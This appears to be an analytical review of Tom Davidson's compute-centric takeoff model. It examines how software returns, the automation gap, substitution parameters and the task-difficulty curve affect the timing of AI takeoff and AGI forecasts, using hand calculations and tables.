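*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reran the model with newer inputs and got full automation around 2030. Effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and AGI requires about 1e32 FLOP. At two years per order of magnitude, the lower requirement accounts for about eight of the 14 years between 2030 and 2044. Most of the rest presumably comes from the faster growth. The update therefore depends heavily on the current growth rates of software, hardware and spending, which are easier to measure than r.

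### Crossing the gap by hand

The effect of r on the 20% to 100% interval is easiest to see without any help from AI. Just after wake-up, spending on the largest run grows at about 97% a year, hardware at 28% and software at 31%, for a total of 156%. A gap of 4 orders of magnitude is a factor of 10,000, so crossing it takes:

ln(10,000) ÷ 1.56 = 5.9 years

Doubling r raises software growth to 62% and total growth to 187%, which shortens the crossing by one year, or 17%, to 4.9 years.

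However, the calculation holds the early growth rates fixed, and spending can't keep growing at 97% a year. Most of that growth comes from giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips, which Davidson expects to provide about 1 order of magnitude. After that, spending grows at only 22% a year. The other 3 orders of magnitude have to come from total growth of 81% a year, so the crossing takes 8.5 years, close to Davidson's own estimate of 8. Doubling r now shortens the crossing by 28%, to 6.2 years.

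Software matters more when the gap is wide. If the gap were only 2 orders of magnitude, the rapid rise in spending would cover most of it, and doubling r would save only half a year out of three.

### With and without AI automation

An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* compares runs with and without AI automation. "Short", "medium" and "long" seem to refer to how soon AGI arrives. Times are in years, and each speed-up is the time without automation divided by the time with it.

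| Scenario | All tasks, without automation | All tasks, with | Speed-up | Research tasks, without automation | Research tasks, with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best guess | 16.5 | 3.7 | 4.5× | 8.8 | 4.4 | 2.0× |
| Medium, best guess | 14.0 | 5.0 | 2.8× | 12.5 | 5.5 | 2.3× |
| Long, best guess | 63.6 | 15.7 | 4.1× | 56.8 | 18.0 | 3.2× |
| Medium, aggressive | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.3× | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5× |
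| Medium, conservative | 46.5 | 27.0 | 1.7× | 49.4 | 32.3 | 1.5× |

Davidson says automation speeds up the crossing by a factor of about 2.5. This is close to the average of the ten comparisons, which range from 1.5 to 4.5.

Without automation, takeoff across the whole economy lasts longer in the short scenario than in the medium one (16.5 years against 14.0), even though AGI should be easier to reach. The likely reason is a shortage of chips. If AGI takes little compute to train, capable AI arrives before there are enough chips to replace billions of workers. Research employs far fewer people, which would explain why takeoff within research lasts only 8.8 years. In this scenario, better software probably shortens takeoff largely by letting the same chips run more AI workers.

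These runs can't show how much of the speed-up comes from software research, because they switch off automation in software research, hardware research and the wider economy together. They may also come from an earlier version of the model, since Davidson's summary gives about 12 years for the best-guess run without automation, rather than 14.0.

We can roughly estimate software's share by extending the hand calculation slightly. Using AI in software research alone cuts the time to cross the gap from 8.5 years to 3.7, making the crossing 2.3 times as fast. The calculation assumes that spending and hardware grow as before, while AI takes over software research tasks as it crosses the gap, following Davidson's curve of task difficulty. A human workforce growing 25% a year does the remaining tasks. λ is two thirds and ρ is −0.5. The calculation also assumes that AI labour is unlimited on every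 task AI can do and that experiments never run short of compute.

That is almost as large as the 2.5-fold effect of automating everything in the FTM. The assumptions about labour and experiments are generous, so the true effect would be smaller, but software research could still account for most of the acceleration. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with results rounded to the nearest half year. When λ changes, r also changes so that the model still fits the same past progress.

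| Change | Years to cross, people only | Years to cross, AI in software research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| r = 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| r = 5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| λ = 0.4 | 8.5 | 5 |
| λ = 1 | 8.5 | 3 |
| ρ = −2 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Software ceiling only 3 orders of magnitude away | 9 | 4.5 |
| Gap of 1 order of magnitude | 1.5 | 1 |
| Gap of 8 orders of magnitude | 20 | 11.5 |

The gap has by far the largest effect in both columns, which agrees with Davidson's ranking. The effect of r is also large, mainly because its range is lopsided. Most of the change comes from the upper bound of 5, which is four times the central value.

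λ makes no difference to steady human research. Once AI joins, it matters a lot, because it limits how much the extra labour can achieve. It still has less effect than r here, whereas Davidson ranks it higher. One reason could be that the penalty slows hardware research too in the FTM, and this calculation applies it only to software.

The software ceiling matters little, even when it is unrealistically close. Without AI, software improves by only about 1 order of magnitude during the crossing, so r falls only a little. Similarly, Davidson found that the physical limit on chips hardly affects the results as long as it is at least 1e25 FLOP per dollar. The software ceiling matters much more for what happens after AGI.

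### Research tasks and total cognitive output

In the random runs, AI takes a median of 4.3 years to go from automating 20% of research tasks to automating 100%, compared with 2.9 years for all cognitive tasks. The research interval is longer, even though the FTM makes research easier to automate, because it starts earlier. AI reaches the 20% mark in research at a median date of late 2036, compared with early 2038 for all cognitive tasks, and both processes finish in about 2043. The research interval therefore includes a slow early period when AI is only starting to help.

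Making research easier to automate *shortens* the interval for the whole economy, because AI is already speeding up research when that interval begins.

The research interval is also less sensitive to how hard AGI is to train. With the median requirement at 1e31, the interval for all tasks falls by about 40%, from 2.9 years to 1.7, while the research interval falls by only 14%, from 4.3 years to 3.7. The research interval may be the better measure for someone interested in AI companies.

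Davidson also measures takeoff by *cognitive output*, the number of remote human workers needed to produce what people and AI produce together. By this measure, takeoff starts when AI has doubled the output people would manage alone and ends when AI has multiplied it by ten. The median length is 2.1 years.

ρ determines how much partial automation is worth, so one might expect it to affect this interval strongly. With ρ at −0.5 and unlimited AI labour, output doubles when AI does 21% of tasks and reaches ten times the original when it does 54%. With ρ at −2, the shares are 37% and 78%. If AI only matches human effort on each task, they are 50% and 90%, whatever ρ is. The whole economy has far more workers to replace than AI research does, so AI labour will probably be less plentiful in the economy as a whole, and the true shares will fall between these two cases.

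On Davidson's curve, with a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, those two points are 1.8 orders of magnitude apart in the first case, 2.0 in the second and 1.8 in the third. A lower ρ therefore delays the interval but hardly widens it. If progress is speeding up by then, AI may cross it faster. The time this takes depends much more on r and λ, which determine how fast software is improving at that point.

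### World output

AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that avoids counting tasks. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By this definition, takeoff is slow in 74% of the random runs, or 49% if AGI takes about 1e31 FLOP to train instead of 1e36. A stricter version requires a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year one, which lowers those shares to 47% and 32%.

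Software assumptions have less influence on these figures than on the others, because better software can't replace factories and equipment. In the report's simplified formula, AI's contribution to economic growth is:

0.5 × share of tasks automated × growth of effective compute

The 0.5 is there because physical capital does half the work. If AI does 60% of cognitive tasks, software growth of 31% a year adds only 9 percentage points to the growth of world output. Even unlimited AI labour would raise output only about sixfold with the same physical capital, according to Davidson's summary. (The full report says about fourfold.)

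In the random runs, world output doubles every 0.7 years during the last year before full automation. Davidson thinks this is much too fast, because the FTM has no delay between developing AI and using it. But the model also leaves out AI's contribution to research outside AI and chips, which would raise output further. The chance of slow takeoff therefore depends heavily on how quickly businesses adopt AI, which software inputs can't represent.

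Davidson guesses that takeoff will be less smooth than Christiano expects. He expects one or two doublings of world output to take a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and he sees a more than 20% chance that one will take less than an eighth as long. He estimates that none of the five doublings since 1913 took less than half as long as the one before.

### How task difficulty is spread

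None of the inputs in the ranking controls the shape of the curve that relates training compute to the share of tasks AI can perform. The simulation divides the gap into seven equal steps and places every other share by counting steps down from AGI:

| Share of tasks | Steps below AGI | Compute with AGI at 1e36 and a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1e36 |
| 50% | 4 | 5e33 |
| 20% | 7 | 1e32 |
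| 10% | 8.5 | 1.4e31 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 3.7e30 |
| 0% | 10.5 | 1e30 |

In the model, evidence about the hardest tasks also changes the estimates for the easiest ones. If AGI takes 1,000 times as much training compute as Davidson thought and the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks stays the same, the compute needed to automate 6%, the level that triggers wake-up, falls about tenfold.

When the last tasks are made harder, investors in the simulation wake up about 2.5 years earlier. A version that fixes the easy tasks relative to the 20% mark avoids this. In that version, the same change to the hardest tasks doesn't affect when investors wake up, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6.

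There is also a problem in the opposite case, where a single new technique is enough for the remaining tasks once AI can do a fifth of them. AGI then requires 1e32 FLOP and the gap nearly disappears. In the original simulation, wake-up comes three years later and AGI only a little over a year earlier. In the altered version, the wake-up date doesn't change and AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts a little under a year in both.

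The shape of the curve can move the AGI date by about as much as doubling r. Davidson isn't fully confident in the shape, and suspects that the stretch from 1% to 20% is wider than in the simulation. In one test, making it roughly as wide as the stretch from 20% to 100% brought AGI forward by a little over two years.

Davidson has two answers. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he concedes that other curves would change the results "somewhat", but suspects that the width of the gap matters most. This holds up fairly well for the length of takeoff, but less well for wake-up and the AGI date. He has also argued that if tasks are bunched together above the 20% mark, they are probably bunched together below it too. That is a reasonable general expectation, but it doesn't help someone whose evidence is only about the hardest tasks, and for them the simulation gives a misleading answer.

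### Changing one input at a time

The ranking also depends on the assumption that one input can change while the others stay put. Real evidence rarely works like that.

Davidson's post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, claims that for a given difficulty of AGI, slower takeoff means earlier AGI. This follows from the simulation when only the gap changes, since a wider gap lets useful AI arrive sooner and help with the research. But if takeoff is slow because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, the same struggle might make the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck and make companies unwilling to pay for AI that thinks for a long time. AGI arrives *later* if the gap widens to 7 orders of magnitude, ρ falls to −1.25, and longer thinking no longer replaces training, even though AGI's training requirement hasn't changed.

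The claim is therefore true of the simulation, but it holds in the real world only if whatever slows takeoff doesn't also delay AGI in other ways. Davidson never argues that this condition is met.

The post also claims that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. Davidson reasons that AI is already improving quickly and will improve faster after the 20% mark, so anything still out of reach ten years later must be much harder. This argument could fail if good training data is scarce. AI might automate the easy tasks and stall on the rest, and investors might then pull out, so that takeoff lasts for decades even though AGI never required very much compute. The FTM can't produce this scenario because it has no separate input for data and assumes that investment keeps growing after wake-up, so the lack of long takeoffs in its results isn't evidence against it.

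Adjusting inputs to cover missing features has the same weakness. Davidson suggests allowing for new kinds of human work by lowering ρ and raising the training requirement. But the requirement would then depend on which jobs exist when AGI arrives, and therefore on the course of events the simulation is supposed to predict. The model has so many inputs that it is hard to check whether the adjusted ones still describe a consistent future.

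The random runs partly address the objection by correlating the growth of investment in different areas, and by correlating the training requirement with both the gap and investment. Epoch AI also redrew the other inputs whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. Davidson suspects these correlations are too strong. But the correlations can only connect inputs the model already has, so they don't account for a data shortage.

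The reviewer of the draft asked for three tests to make the ranking more reliable. They would average each input's effect over many values of the other inputs, instead of measuring it only at their best guesses, measure how pairs of inputs interact, and correlate each input with the results across all the random runs. These tests matter because an input's effect can depend on the other conditions. In the table of hand calculations, λ has no effect on steady human research but a large effect after AI joins in.

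The training requirement and the gap seem likely to keep the top two places in the ranking. Their plausible values span many orders of magnitude, and no reasonable interaction would make them unimportant. The order of the next few parameters is much less certain, because different starting values could easily put r above λ, or ρ above both.

### Software as a multiplier

Beyond the model's inputs, the reviewer also questioned its more basic assumption that software *multiplies* physical compute. In the FTM, an algorithm that doubles efficiency does so for small and huge training runs alike.

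Research on language models suggests otherwise. In one study, prediction error was proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.167 for LSTMs and −0.197 for transformers. The two designs performed equally well at about 3.5e18 FLOP. Above that, the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows as the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.18, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

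The transformer's advantage would grow by a further factor of 150 between 1e24 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2022, and 1e36. The FTM would omit those 2.2 orders of magnitude. At the 81% growth rate in the hand calculation, they amount to about six years, twice the effect of doubling r on the AGI date. The reviewer thought that three such changes of design before AGI could together produce a factor of several million. That extrapolates a long way from one comparison, and a new design may not improve with scale as the transformer did. But if even one more does, larger training runs will be enough to raise software efficiency, and the FTM will underestimate the contribution of spending and hardware.

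The reviewer expected the FTM's predictions to differ from reality and suggested testing the model by starting the simulation in 2012 and checking its forecast for the next ten years. This would be a weak test, since Davidson chose several inputs to fit that decade. The years since 2023 are a better test, and the model's investment forecast has already proved wrong. Its median date for wake-up is 2036, but OpenAI's spending on compute was more than tripling every year by 2025.
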